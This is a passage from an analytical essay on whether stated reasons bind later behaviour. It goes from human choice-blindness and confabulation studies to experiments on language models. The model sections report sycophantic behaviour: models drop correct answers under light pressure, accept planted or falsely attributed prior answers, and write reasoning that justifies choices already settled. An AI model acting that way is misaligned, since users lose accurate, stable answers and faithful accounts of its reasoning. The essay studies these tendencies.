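Participants chose their original face again 93 percent of the time when they had received the face they really chose, but only 57 percent of the time after a switch, including switches they noticed. When they hadn't noticed the switch, they returned to their original choice 44 percent of the time, so they more often picked the face they had first rejected and then praised. The flaw that Chen and Risen found in older studies doesn't explain this, because the experimenters decided which choices to switch.

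Participants had also spent longer looking at the face they were explaining, and people tend to like what is familiar. Johansson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with two groups of 20. One group went through the card trick. The other openly received either the chosen or the rejected face and looked at it for ten seconds without explaining anything.

| | Chose the same face again after holding the chosen one | Chose the same face again after holding the rejected one |
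|---|---|---|
| Card trick and explanation | 83% | 62% |
| Looking only, no trick | 88% | 78% |

Johansson and colleagues compare the two figures on the right, 62 and 78 percent, and conclude that familiarity cannot be the mechanism. But the groups also differed slightly when nothing was switched. Allowing for that, the trick lowered consistency by

(83.3 − 61.6) − (88.3 − 78.3) = 11.7 percentage points

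more than looking did. Each percentage rests on only 60 choices, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

Better evidence against familiarity comes from Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. They ran a computerized version with 32 people in Singapore and found no relation between how long participants looked at a face and how much they came to prefer it. They also addressed a possible order effect. In the Swedish experiment, people rated the face they had supposedly chosen before the rejected one, which might have affected their ratings. Taya and colleagues had people rate every face separately, in random order, about six minutes after choosing. Preferences still moved toward the faces people believed they had picked, but the effect was gone when 25 of the participants rated the faces again about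 two weeks later.

### Altering political answers

Political opinions are usually more stable than a preference between two strangers' faces, which is easily changed or lost. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested political opinions in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants.

Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals, such as having the state take over the running of schools from local authorities. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these across the midpoint of the scale, so someone who supported a policy now appeared to oppose it. Participants read each of the four proposals aloud and said where their answer lay, and half also had to explain why they held that view. They could change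 any answer they thought was wrong. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more about a week after that.

Participants accepted 52 percent of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second. They were more likely to correct an altered answer if they had been confident in the original. In the second experiment, people who did better on a short test of careful reasoning also corrected more answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

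Accepting an altered answer had a large effect. A week later, 41 percent of these opinions in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second were still on the opposite side from where they had started. For answers that nobody had altered, the figures were 12 and 17 percent. The combined estimates from both experiments give these average shifts toward the altered answer, in points on a 100-point scale:

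| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it, only read it aloud | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted it and explained it | 30 | 20 |
| Corrected it, only read it aloud | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected it, asked to explain | 4 | 2 |

This is much more than the half point on a nine-point scale that came from writing an essay in favor of higher tuition fees. One difference is that the essay writers knew they were arguing for something they opposed.

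Giving arguments seems to have enlarged the shift by about 10 points among accepted answers, and Strandberg and colleagues treat this as a main finding. But having to explain an answer also seems to have helped people notice that it was wrong. Those asked for reasons corrected 53 and 56 percent of the altered answers in the two experiments, while those who only read the answers aloud corrected 44 and 46 percent. So the accepted answers in the two groups come from slightly different sorts of people. Someone with a fairly firm view might accept the wrong answer if she only has to read it aloud, but catch it when she tries to defend it.

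A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that out of every 100 altered answers, people accept 55 when they only read them aloud and 45 when they have to explain them. Suppose also that the ten extra acceptances come from people whose opinions will not move at all. If the average shift among the 55 is 20 points, the other 45 must have moved by

20 × 55 / 45 ≈ 24 points

The average would then rise from 20 to 24 even if nobody found her own arguments persuasive. This fairly extreme assumption still accounts for less than half of the gap. The arguments may well contribute to the shift, but probably less than the comparison among accepted answers suggests. Across all altered answers, accepted or not, people who gave reasons moved only about 3 points further in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant.

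In the second experiment, Strandberg and colleagues also timed the explanations, which lasted 93 seconds on average. People who accepted an altered answer did not shift more if they talked longer, but people who eventually corrected one did, moving slightly toward the answer they had rejected. Strandberg and colleagues had noticed informally that these people often began defending the altered answer before they realized it was wrong. Perhaps an argument can still influence a speaker who has rejected its conclusion, or perhaps people with less settled opinions simply take longer to spot the error.

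### The false belief or the invented reason

There are two ways to explain these shifts. The participant may come to believe she gave the altered answer and infer that it must be her opinion, as Bem's self-perception theory would predict. In that case, her arguments make little difference. Alternatively, looking for arguments may persuade her, regardless of whose answer she thinks she is defending.

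People do seem to form false beliefs about their past answers. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants later had to recall their original answers. They misreported the original 70 percent of the time when they had accepted an altered answer, nearly always in the direction of the alteration, and 19 percent of the time when the answer had not been altered. A false belief can also change behavior when nobody argues for anything. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and they ate less egg salad, even four months later.

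But a false belief may not be necessary. In one experiment from *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, researchers told people that their choices between faces had been random. People still gave the chosen faces higher ratings than before.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter would need four groups:

| | Gives reasons for the answer | Gives no reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the answer is her own | altered and explained | altered and read aloud |
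| Knows it is not her own | hypothetical and explained | hypothetical and read aloud |

Strandberg and colleagues ran the two groups in the top row. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues ran the two on the left, along with a control group who explained their real answers. They asked 145 students about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they would be useful. One group explained answers that the researchers had secretly changed to show less avoidance, and 80 percent of them didn't notice. Another group explained similar answers that they knew were hypothetical.

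A week later, both groups reported less avoidance on those questions, with no large difference between them. Olson and colleagues propose that believing the answer is one's own and explaining it each have an effect. Their proposal fits the other evidence, but with about 48 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly big difference (a *d* of nearly 0.6). Neither study tested all four conditions. More importantly for causal binding, neither assigned people different reasons for the same answer, as the invented coffee experiment does, so neither can show that the content of a reason matters.

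Olson and colleagues found a sign that such a reason may have little effect on later choices. The change in students' answers did not spread to other questions on the same scale, or to related measures such as life satisfaction. This was despite the fact that a student who says she faces unpleasant feelings because they teach her something has a reason to answer many other questions differently. A thesis from Utrecht University had a similar result. People adopted a confabulated reason for what they had done, but did not build it into their self-concept, their general idea of what they are like. These results suggest that a person might keep the opinion she defended, and even the reason she gave for it, without applying that reason to anything else.

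Strandberg and colleagues also mention the possibility that explaining an answer to someone works partly as a public commitment, an idea close to Altay and Mercier's argument about reputation. They suggest testing it by varying how much the speaker's role commits her, for example by comparing a politician with an entertainer. *The right face at the wrong place* raises the related idea that a desire to be consistent leads people to repeat choices they think they made. If so, people who care most about consistency should shift most, but nobody had yet studied whether they do.

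### Do people really fail to notice?

Participants in these experiments might notice that they've been given the wrong photograph and decide not to mention it, since they usually have no instructions to report anything odd. Researchers in Tübingen tested this possibility in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between pictures on a screen, and on eight of 30 trials they then saw the one they had rejected. Their pupils widened more on those trials, whether or not they said anything.

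This conflicts with earlier work by Johansson and colleagues, who reported that pupils widened for switches people had detected and that undetected switches looked like ordinary trials. The new experiments are also small. In one, only 11 people contributed pupil data for switches they neither reported at the time nor identified afterwards.

If many participants do notice, their explanations are more like polite answers than confabulations. Their later choices would still have changed, but these participants would belong in the bottom row of the table, with people who knowingly explain an answer that isn't theirs. The political surveys seem less open to this worry because participants had a button for changing answers, and the experimenter reminded anyone who hesitated that they could use it. It is also hard to see why someone who was only being polite would later misremember her original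 answer.

### Living up to a confabulation

Psychologists usually judge a confabulation by whether it describes the past correctly. In *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) argue that what the speaker does afterwards also matters. People normally take a speaker's word about her own mind over anyone else's, which philosophers call first-person authority. Strijbos and de Bruin, building on work by Victoria McGeer, argue that she keeps this authority partly by living up to what she says about herself.

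Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a parent who concludes, after honest reflection, that time with the children matters more than promotion, but who keeps working late. When the parent's spouse objects, the parent reflects again and sincerely reaches the same conclusion. After enough rounds of this, the spouse stops listening, because the parent's habits haven't changed. They use the case against the philosopher Richard Moran, who bases first-person authority on a person's ability to make up her mind by weighing reasons. The parent has done that repeatedly and still works late.

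In de Bruin and Strijbos (2019), *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?*, a shopper called Josephine takes part in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. She picks a pair because of its position but says she chose it for its knitting pattern. From then on she buys only stockings with that pattern and recommends them to friends. De Bruin and Strijbos accept that her original explanation is still false. But when she says a year later that she likes that pattern, they think people should take her word for it, because she has made it true. (Whether the pattern has thereby become her real reason is a further question.)

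They call this upward self-regulation, which means changing one's actions to fit one's words. Josephine could also regulate herself downward, by changing her words to fit her actions. If she repeated the experiment and said that she had probably just picked the pair on the right, other people could again rely on her account of herself.

Clinical confabulation is different. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe amnesia, make up reasons that contradict their past and that they cannot live up to later. They often don't realize that they are ill, so they don't keep a diary or ask others to correct them. Strijbos and de Bruin also describe Mrs. M., a 76-year-old woman whose left side was paralyzed after a stroke. She could give the day and the approximate time correctly, but insisted that both her hands were equally strong. When her doctor asked her to point with her left hand, she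 didn't move. When he asked why, she said she hadn't wanted to.

In their blog post *Self-know-how and the Gap between Saying and Doing*, de Bruin and Strijbos emphasize how people handle such mismatches. Nobody's words and actions fit perfectly, and they remark in the 2019 paper that someone who could always explain away an inconsistency would not seem trustworthy. An ordinary speaker who hears that she has contradicted herself can admit a mistake, change what she does, or find a better description. Mrs. M. could do none of these about her arm.

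Bortolotti objects to the requirement that what people say about themselves predict what they do, because most people's mental lives aren't that stable. De Bruin and Strijbos reply that the standard depends on what is at stake. It matters little whether Josephine sticks to one kind of stocking, but someone who says that she loves her children equally, or that discrimination is wrong, should expect people to watch what she does.

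De Bruin and Strijbos point out that the classic confabulation studies were not designed to test whether people can bring their words and actions together. The follow-up studies come closer to testing this. After an unnoticed switch, participants later chose the face they had just praised 56 percent of the time, and nearly half of the altered political opinions they had accepted were still on the new side a week later. By the standard of living up to one's words, these people did moderately well. But they had not regulated themselves, because they did not know that their words and choices differed and so had no reason to bring them into line. The new preference for a face disappeared within about two weeks, and no one objected.

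People also resist correction more than the theory might suggest. After an earlier experiment by Johansson and colleagues, 85 percent of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed such a switch. When the researchers revealed the trick, some questioned whether it had happened. De Bruin and Strijbos expect that a video would have persuaded them, which is plausible but untested. A better test would show people that a later choice didn't match the reason they gave, then record whether they change the choice, withdraw the reason, or carry on as before. If most healthy people carried on as before, it would be harder to distinguish everyday from clinical confabulation this way.

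### Reasons the speaker never believed

Researchers take participants in choice blindness experiments to be mostly sincere, but the corrupt finance minister is not. She has no false belief about her motives to carry forward, so if the reason she gave binds her later, it must be because other people hold her to it.

The political theorist Jon Elster argues that even an insincere reason can constrain the person who gives it, an effect he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". He developed the idea partly by studying the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789. Someone who tells an assembly that a proposal would make him rich will win few votes, so he looks for a general principle that happens to favor him. Elster argues that he is then limited by that principle, because his listeners will conclude he never meant it if he abandons it as soon as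 it becomes inconvenient. They will also be suspicious of a principle that matches his interests too neatly, so he may have to pick one that works partly against him. The result can be fairer than open bargaining, even if nobody is sincere.

Suppose that the year after the sugar tax, a colleague of the minister proposes banning cartoon characters on children's drinks. The ban would hurt her husband's drinks company, but the minister can hardly reply that children's health is none of the government's business. She can still say that the ban would not work, or quietly delay it. Elster's mechanism rules out only some responses, much as the manager could still refuse Ana but not Tom.

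This pressure also depends on an audience that remembers what the speaker said. It can stop a hypocrite from dropping a good principle, but it can also stop an honest person from dropping a bad one. James Madison later defended the secrecy of the Philadelphia convention by saying that delegates who had committed themselves publicly at the start would have felt that consistency required them to hold their ground. In private, they could give up an opinion once they no longer believed it.

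### The enlargement of the European Union

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described a case of this kind in 2001. After communism collapsed in 1989, countries such as Poland and Hungary wanted to join the European Community, which became part of the European Union in 1993. Germany and Britain were in favor. France, Spain and several other members had less to gain, and worried about losing influence or sharing farm payments and regional aid with poorer countries. Every member had a veto, and the applicants depended on the Community far more than the reverse. Schimmelfennig argued that if only interests and bargaining power had mattered, the reluctant members should have prevailed.

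At first the European Community offered the new democracies trade and association agreements without promising membership. But for decades its members had described it as a union of European democracies, open to any others that wished to join, and had called the division of the continent artificial. They risked little by saying this while the Soviet Union made it impossible for Poland or Hungary to apply. Once such countries could apply, they and their supporters quoted these statements to the members. The reluctant governments could not say openly that the principle had applied only while nobody could use it. In 1993 all the members agreed that the new democracies could join once they met certain conditions, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

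Schimmelfennig calls this "rhetorical entrapment". It doesn't require anyone to change their mind about enlargement, or the supporters to be sincere. Germany and Britain used the Community's principles to advance their own interests.

Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued in 2003 that interests explain the outcome well enough. In their view, existing members expected to gain in the long run from new markets and stable neighbors. The costs were modest because the applicants' economies were small and the members could limit what they paid. The applicants had to accept most of the terms they were offered, as the weaker side in a negotiation usually does. Farm payments to the new members began at a quarter of the old members' level, and the old members could keep out workers from most of the new ones for up to seven years.

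It is hard to say how much the promises mattered, because we cannot observe a Europe in which governments never made them. The best evidence for entrapment would be private records showing that a government dropped its opposition because of its past statements, while still expecting to lose from enlargement. Records showing that it had come to expect a gain would favor Moravcsik and Vachudova. The two accounts may also explain different parts of the outcome. The stated principle made it hard to refuse the applicants altogether, but it did not cover farm payments or work permits, and the existing members bargained hard over those and largely won.

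## Does a language model's stated reason bind the rest of a conversation?

A language model's earlier reasons will usually affect what it writes later in a conversation, because everything it has written so far is part of the input for its next word. Nobody has to quote those reasons back to it, as Poland and Hungary had to quote the European Community's old statements. It is harder to tell whether the reasons work as commitments or just as more text.

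### How earlier words change later ones

Let *x* stand for a question, together with the conversation that led up to it, and let *y* be a possible answer. The model gives *y* some probability, p(y | x). If the conversation also contains a reason *r* that the model stated earlier, the probability becomes p(y | x, r). The reason has influenced the answer if

p(y | x, r) ≠ p(y | x)

Suppose an assistant has recommended a coffee that is both cheap and fairly traded, and the user then asks it to choose between a cheap coffee and a fairly traded one. With invented figures, it might pick the fairly traded one 50 percent of the time if it gave no reason for its first recommendation, 65 percent if it mentioned the growers, and 40 percent if it mentioned the price. Both reasons had an influence, but that is a low standard, because almost any extra sentence will move the probabilities slightly. The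 25-point gap between the two reasons is stronger evidence, because the two conversations differ only in which reason they contain.

The formula does not depend on who wrote *r*. The user could have typed the remark about growers, or pasted it from an advertisement, and the probabilities might have moved just as far. A commitment, by contrast, binds the speaker who made it. The manager commits himself when he says that Priya can stay at home because of her commute, but a visitor who repeats his remark does not.

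*The belief-action gap in language model agents* shows that written reasoning can influence a model's choice even when it was written for a different situation. In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b moved through a small maze and wrote out its reasoning before each step. The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, and made the model choose immediately. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally chosen for that prompt a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

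Researchers can look for something closer to a commitment by keeping the words the same and changing only whether the model treats them as its own.

### The pull of the model's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with questions about geography. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, and it replied with a letter. A second prompt reported advice from another model with a stated accuracy and asked Gemma to answer again. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no opinion. They let Gemma see its first answer in half of the cases and replaced that answer with "xx" in the rest.

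Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1 percent when it could. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0 and 39.2 percent. When the adviser gave no opinion and the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed it.

The researchers then told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 31.3 percent of the time when it was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was visible. Seeing the answer therefore made essentially no difference, compared with a difference of about 19 points when the answer was Gemma's own.

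Kumaran and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for why Gemma kept its first answers. The first was that Gemma was copying the earlier letter without rereading the question. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of the wrong answers but only 8.8 percent of its own, so it was not just copying. The second explanation was that anything in the context window outweighs what a model learned in training. They invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the window. Gemma still kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible.

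This is more than the formula requires, because the same letter in the same place had a different effect depending on whether it was Gemma's own answer or another model's. The difference is also hard to defend as good reasoning, since another model's answer is new evidence, whereas Gemma could work out its own answer again from the question. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier answer as a stand-in for whatever evidence led to it. They found the same bias in GPT-4o and in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

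But Gemma had stated only a letter, without a reason. The experiment shows that Gemma favors its own answers, but it didn't test whether Gemma also favors its own reasons.

### Newer models and planted answers

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested whether the pull persists in newer models. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale running from one option to the other. They then asked again, telling the model in a note that it, the user or another AI had previously chosen a position that the model had not preferred. They counted the model as adopting that position if it then gave the position a higher probability than its original answer.

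GPT-4o, released in 2024, adopted 91 percent of the positions described as its own, 44 percent of those described as the user's and 17 percent of those described as another AI's. Most of the effect depended on the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the position about 81 percent of the time when a note began "Note that your previous answer was", and 13 percent of the time when "your" was removed.

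The effect was much weaker in newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted 12 percent of the positions attributed to it in the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 19 percent. For GPT-5.4, attributing the position to it instead of to another AI changed the rate by only 5 points. Qwen-3.7-Max still adopted 42 percent.

Wang and Koch's results don't show that newer models are less attached to what they have said, because Wang and Koch made up the answers they attributed to the models. Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, showed Gemma answers it had really given. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that some models can detect words in their own replies that are not theirs, so a newer model might ignore a made-up answer and still hold to its real ones. Wang and Koch also acknowledge that newer models tend to be more capable, so we can't tell whether age or capability explains the difference.

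Wang and Koch then added an argument for the model's original answer to see how often the model would keep the planted one. GPT-4o kept the planted answer in 26 percent of the cases where it had adopted it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 47 percent. Wang and Koch compare this to human commitment, saying that the model defends a position because it adopted it a round earlier. That claim seems too strong, because the follow-up was a separate request that repeated the note and does not appear to have included the model's own acceptance of the position. The result may show only that the note still had some effect when an argument opposed it.

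### Giving way to criticism

Models also tend to abandon their answers too easily when someone disagrees. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time says a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so it should stay with b. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, on average. A change that large would take the model in this example down to about 37 percent, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved it only about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

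Gemma was somewhat less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible, but it still overreacted to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human approval has made models too deferential. They note that deference alone doesn't explain everything, since it should also make a model overreact to advice that agrees with it.

In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, a model gave its view on a dilemma, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and answered again. The more capable models mostly kept their view if at least one copy supported it. When all three copies disagreed, the probability of their original answer fell below one half in about 42 percent of trials, compared with about 92 percent for the two less capable models.

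These two tendencies make a conversation hard to predict. The model will probably keep its earlier answer if nobody objects, but it may drop that answer over an objection that should barely have lowered its confidence.

### Essays and the illusion of choice

The studies so far involve answers given without arguments. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) used the essay method from research on cognitive dissonance in people to test whether writing an essay arguing for or against a political leader would change how GPT-4o rated him.

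In the larger of their two studies, GPT-4o wrote 300 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 300 against him, and 300 on an unrelated subject. After each essay, it rated Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia. The researchers prompted it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

For half of the essays, the prompt simply demanded one side. For the other half, it told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one side would be more useful. The table gives its average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall average:

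| Essay | Told which to write | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated subject | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the position argued in the essay, and moved further when the prompt offered a choice. Compared with writing the unrelated essay, writing in favor raised the rating by 0.95 when GPT-4o had no choice and by 1.24 when it supposedly had one. The shift without a choice was therefore about three quarters as large as the shift with one.

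Lehr and colleagues suggest that part could be explained by a context window effect, in which a page of praise makes more praise likely to follow. But they argue that this can't explain why choice mattered, and conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analog of human selfhood. They also checked whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when offered a choice. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and adjusting for its ratings barely changed the result.

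A weakness of this argument is that the offer of a choice is also text in the context window. A model might respond differently to a prompt that says "freely choose" than to one that gives an order for many reasons that have nothing to do with a self. A published commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, makes a similar point about seemingly irrelevant features of prompts. It also reports that an essay's tone affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it.

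In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had described mimicry of human dissonance, not sentience, and that new data invalidate the critics' evidence. The two sides disagree most directly about whether it matters who wrote the essay. If an essay by someone else shifts the ratings just as much, the main effect is ordinary influence, though the smaller effect of choice would still need explaining.

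In the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, students who felt free to refuse changed their views no more than students who were told to write. GPT-4o's behavior therefore fits the textbook account of people better than it fits those students. It may have learned the pattern from text about people, but the experiment didn't test this. The effects are also very large by human standards, with a *d* of 4.2 between the two kinds of essay when GPT-4o had a choice. But repeated runs of one model probably vary less than different people do, which makes *d* larger.

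Other researchers use "dissonance" for a different problem. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026), for example, studies how models respond to outside evidence against their views.

The essay and geography results may be consistent. A bare letter contains no argument, so it can matter only because of its source, whereas the arguments in an essay can influence a model regardless of who wrote them. If reasons work more like essays than like letters, a model's stated reason could strongly influence a conversation even if the model gives it no extra weight for being its own.

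### Choice blindness with the record in view

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapts the switched-photograph trick to a task used to train language models. Companies often ask people which of two chatbot replies is better and train models on the answers. Wu had 50 people do this. Four times each, Wu showed them on the next page the reply they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why.

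They caught only 9 percent of the switches. One person had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which said Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information". Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the switched one, which suggests those people partly remembered their choice.

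Wu then tried a version on language models. A model picked the better of two replies and explained its choice, and the next message thanked it for picking the other one and asked for more detail. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 of these false attributions. In the remaining case, it had called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, then described it as focused and clear.

DeepSeek-V3's original answer was still in the conversation, so the model only had to read it. This result therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 has better self-knowledge than people do. A fair comparison would let the human participants consult a signed note of each choice.

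The tests would still differ if the experimenter removed the record, because a person may remember a photograph that is gone, while a model whose answer is no longer in the context window can only consider the question again. The experimenter could also rewrite the record, but then the only clue to the change is that the model would not have given that answer. This tests whether the model can recognize its own preferences or style, not whether it remembers a choice.

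The main experiment covered fifteen models. Nine accepted at most 1.5 percent of the false attributions, and the other six accepted between 4 and 33 percent. Wu then repeated the experiment with the reasons removed from the record, leaving only the letter of the chosen reply. Four models accepted significantly more false attributions in this version. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, although the record still showed its real choice. One model accepted fewer, and six rejected nearly all of them in both versions.

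For those four models, the stated reasons seem to have helped keep the answer from changing. Wu attributes this to text matching, since a paragraph praising reply B clashes with "you preferred A" more obviously than a single letter does. That is plausible, and if it is right, a reason still has an effect beyond the answer it supports. But the effect is on whether the model accepts a false account of a choice it has already made. Wu also compared reasons only with no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether different reasons would have different effects.

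In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind. The median of the thirteen models gave in 91.4 percent of the time. Models that had corrected a false record of their choice abandoned their actual choice under light pressure.

This complicates the comparison with Altay and Mercier's theory, in which an audience holds speakers to their reasons, because a language model's audience can also lead it to abandon them. Suppose the employer's assistant has recommended home working for Priya because of her commute, and a user says that commutes shouldn't count. If the assistant drops the reason without hearing any argument, it has not changed its mind in the way Pettit's account allows. A different user might get it to apply the same reason to Tom just by reminding it of what it said. In both cases, the latest message may influence the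 assistant more than the reason does.

### When does the model make its choice?

The maze experiments suggest that a model can make its choice before it writes out its reasoning, so reasoning that comes before an answer can be a justification, just like an explanation that follows one.

The researchers interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. The average probability it gave to the move it would eventually make rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49 percent of the way through. When the model explicitly announced a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

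About half of the reasoning therefore came after the model had, in this sense, chosen. Those passages are roughly like the new vegetarian's account of her diet, though a reader would probably take them for deliberation. They could still affect the choice. When the researchers added a sentence supporting the current favorite, its average probability rose from 0.76 to 0.99. The model's own later reasoning may also have helped keep its choice stable, but the experiment did not test that directly.

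Shkolnikov uses his guessing game to warn against a related mistake, which he calls "deferred commitment". The mistake is to treat a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason existed earlier. He played the game with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he told them to choose one of ten options secretly, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt specified the secret choice, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent.

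He found the same with reasons. If the text already contained a secret choice and a reason for it, the models later reported that reason, but if a choice had only just been drawn at random, they explained that choice instead. Models can therefore reliably carry a reason forward once it is in the text.

The maze study largely avoids this mistake because it measured what the model would do at each point, rather than asking it afterwards when it had decided. Even so, interrupting the model adds text that prompts it to answer, so saying that its choice had settled means only that it would have given the same answer at any later interruption.

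Shkolnikov's warning also applies to apparent consistency. Suppose the assistant recommends that Priya work from home on Fridays, and later in the same conversation recommends the same for Tom, adding, "As I said, long commutes matter." The first reason may have produced the second recommendation, or the assistant might have recommended the same for Tom anyway and then cited the earlier reason. To find out, someone would have to rerun the conversation with a different reason for the first recommendation.

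### Separating the reason from the answer

Asking a model for reasons can change what it chooses. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. Asking for one sentence moved most of the models trained mainly for conversation closer to choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff, and asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. More than half of the models trained for reasoning hardly changed.

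Ge and colleagues say they did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it. The order matters because an explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer. Any change in the answer would then have to come from the request for an explanation or from hidden reasoning. As with the housing questions, the models wrote their own explanations, so nobody controlled which reason they gave.

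The experiments differ in what the researchers changed and in what they measured afterwards:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | whether the model saw its answer, and whose it was | the answer to the same question |
| Wang and Koch | whose answer the planted position was | the answer to the same dilemma |
| Lehr and colleagues | the side of the essay, and the offer of a choice | ratings of the person in the essay |
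| Wu | whether the record included reasons | acceptance of a false account of the choice |
| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | the reasoning text | the move under consideration |
| Ge and colleagues | the kind of explanation requested | the choice between the same gambles |

Wu comes closest to isolating the effect of the reason, by removing the reasons from the record and keeping the answer. The maze experiments change the reasoning, but they also change the conclusion it points to. None of the six keeps the answer fixed, swaps one reason for another and then asks for a new decision.

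The methods in the table could be combined to do this. An experimenter would start with the recommendation of a coffee that is both cheap and fairly traded, vary the reason, and also vary whether the conversation presents that recommendation and its reason as the model's own or as another model's. The next question would set price against ethics. The results might look like this, again with invented figures for how often the model picks the fairly traded coffee:

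| Reason for the first recommendation | Presented as the model's own | Presented as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The growers got a fair price | 65% | 58% |
| It was the cheapest | 40% | 48% |

The reason makes a difference of 25 points when it is the model's own and 10 points when it is not. The 10 points are influence that any text might have. The remainder,

(65 − 40) − (58 − 48) = 15 points

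depends on the reason being the model's own. It would be the nearest thing in a single conversation to the pull of a commitment, although it would not show that anyone could fairly hold the model to its reason.

The geography experiment suggests that the remainder would be well above zero, since Gemma's answer had no effect once it was attributed to another model. But the commentary on the Putin essays suggests that it might be close to zero, since the essays influenced GPT-4o regardless of who wrote them. To keep newer models from recognizing a planted reason, the experimenter could again use reasons that the model really gave, leaving them in place in one group of conversations and attributing the same words to another model in the other group.

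## Can a model be made to live by the reasons it states?

By default, a reason that a language model gives in one conversation has no effect on the next. When the employer's assistant considers Tom's request on Wednesday, it may well mention long commutes again, but only because the same weights tend to produce the same reasons. It would be just as likely to mention them if it had cited the team's needs on Monday instead.

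A reason carries over to a new conversation only if someone saves it for the model to reread or trains the model on it. Saving is simpler. The employer could have the assistant write a note after each decision, such as "Approved Fridays at home for Priya because she travels two hours each way", and load the notes whenever a new request comes in. The note would influence the answer about Tom in the same way as any earlier text in a conversation, and no more reliably.

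Much would depend on the note. If it records only that Priya got her Fridays, the assistant has a precedent but must guess what Tom has in common with her. If the software looks up notes by employee name, it won't find Priya's when Tom applies. The wording may matter too, since Gemma kept an answer more often when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. And if someone edits the file, the assistant has no memory to check it against. (People are not much better protected, since participants in the political surveys accepted about half of the altered answers.)

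Training affects every later conversation without the need for notes, because it changes the model's weights. But developers already train models both to describe good principles and to behave well, and models still often fail to act on the principles they describe.

### What models say when asked and what they do

Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measured this gap in *Alignment Revisited* using economists' distinction between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest. They wrote 23 general questions and paired each with several concrete scenarios. GPT-4.1 said yes when asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenario, a driverless car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else. GPT-4.1 chose to swerve when that meant hitting one person, but not when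 it meant hitting two.

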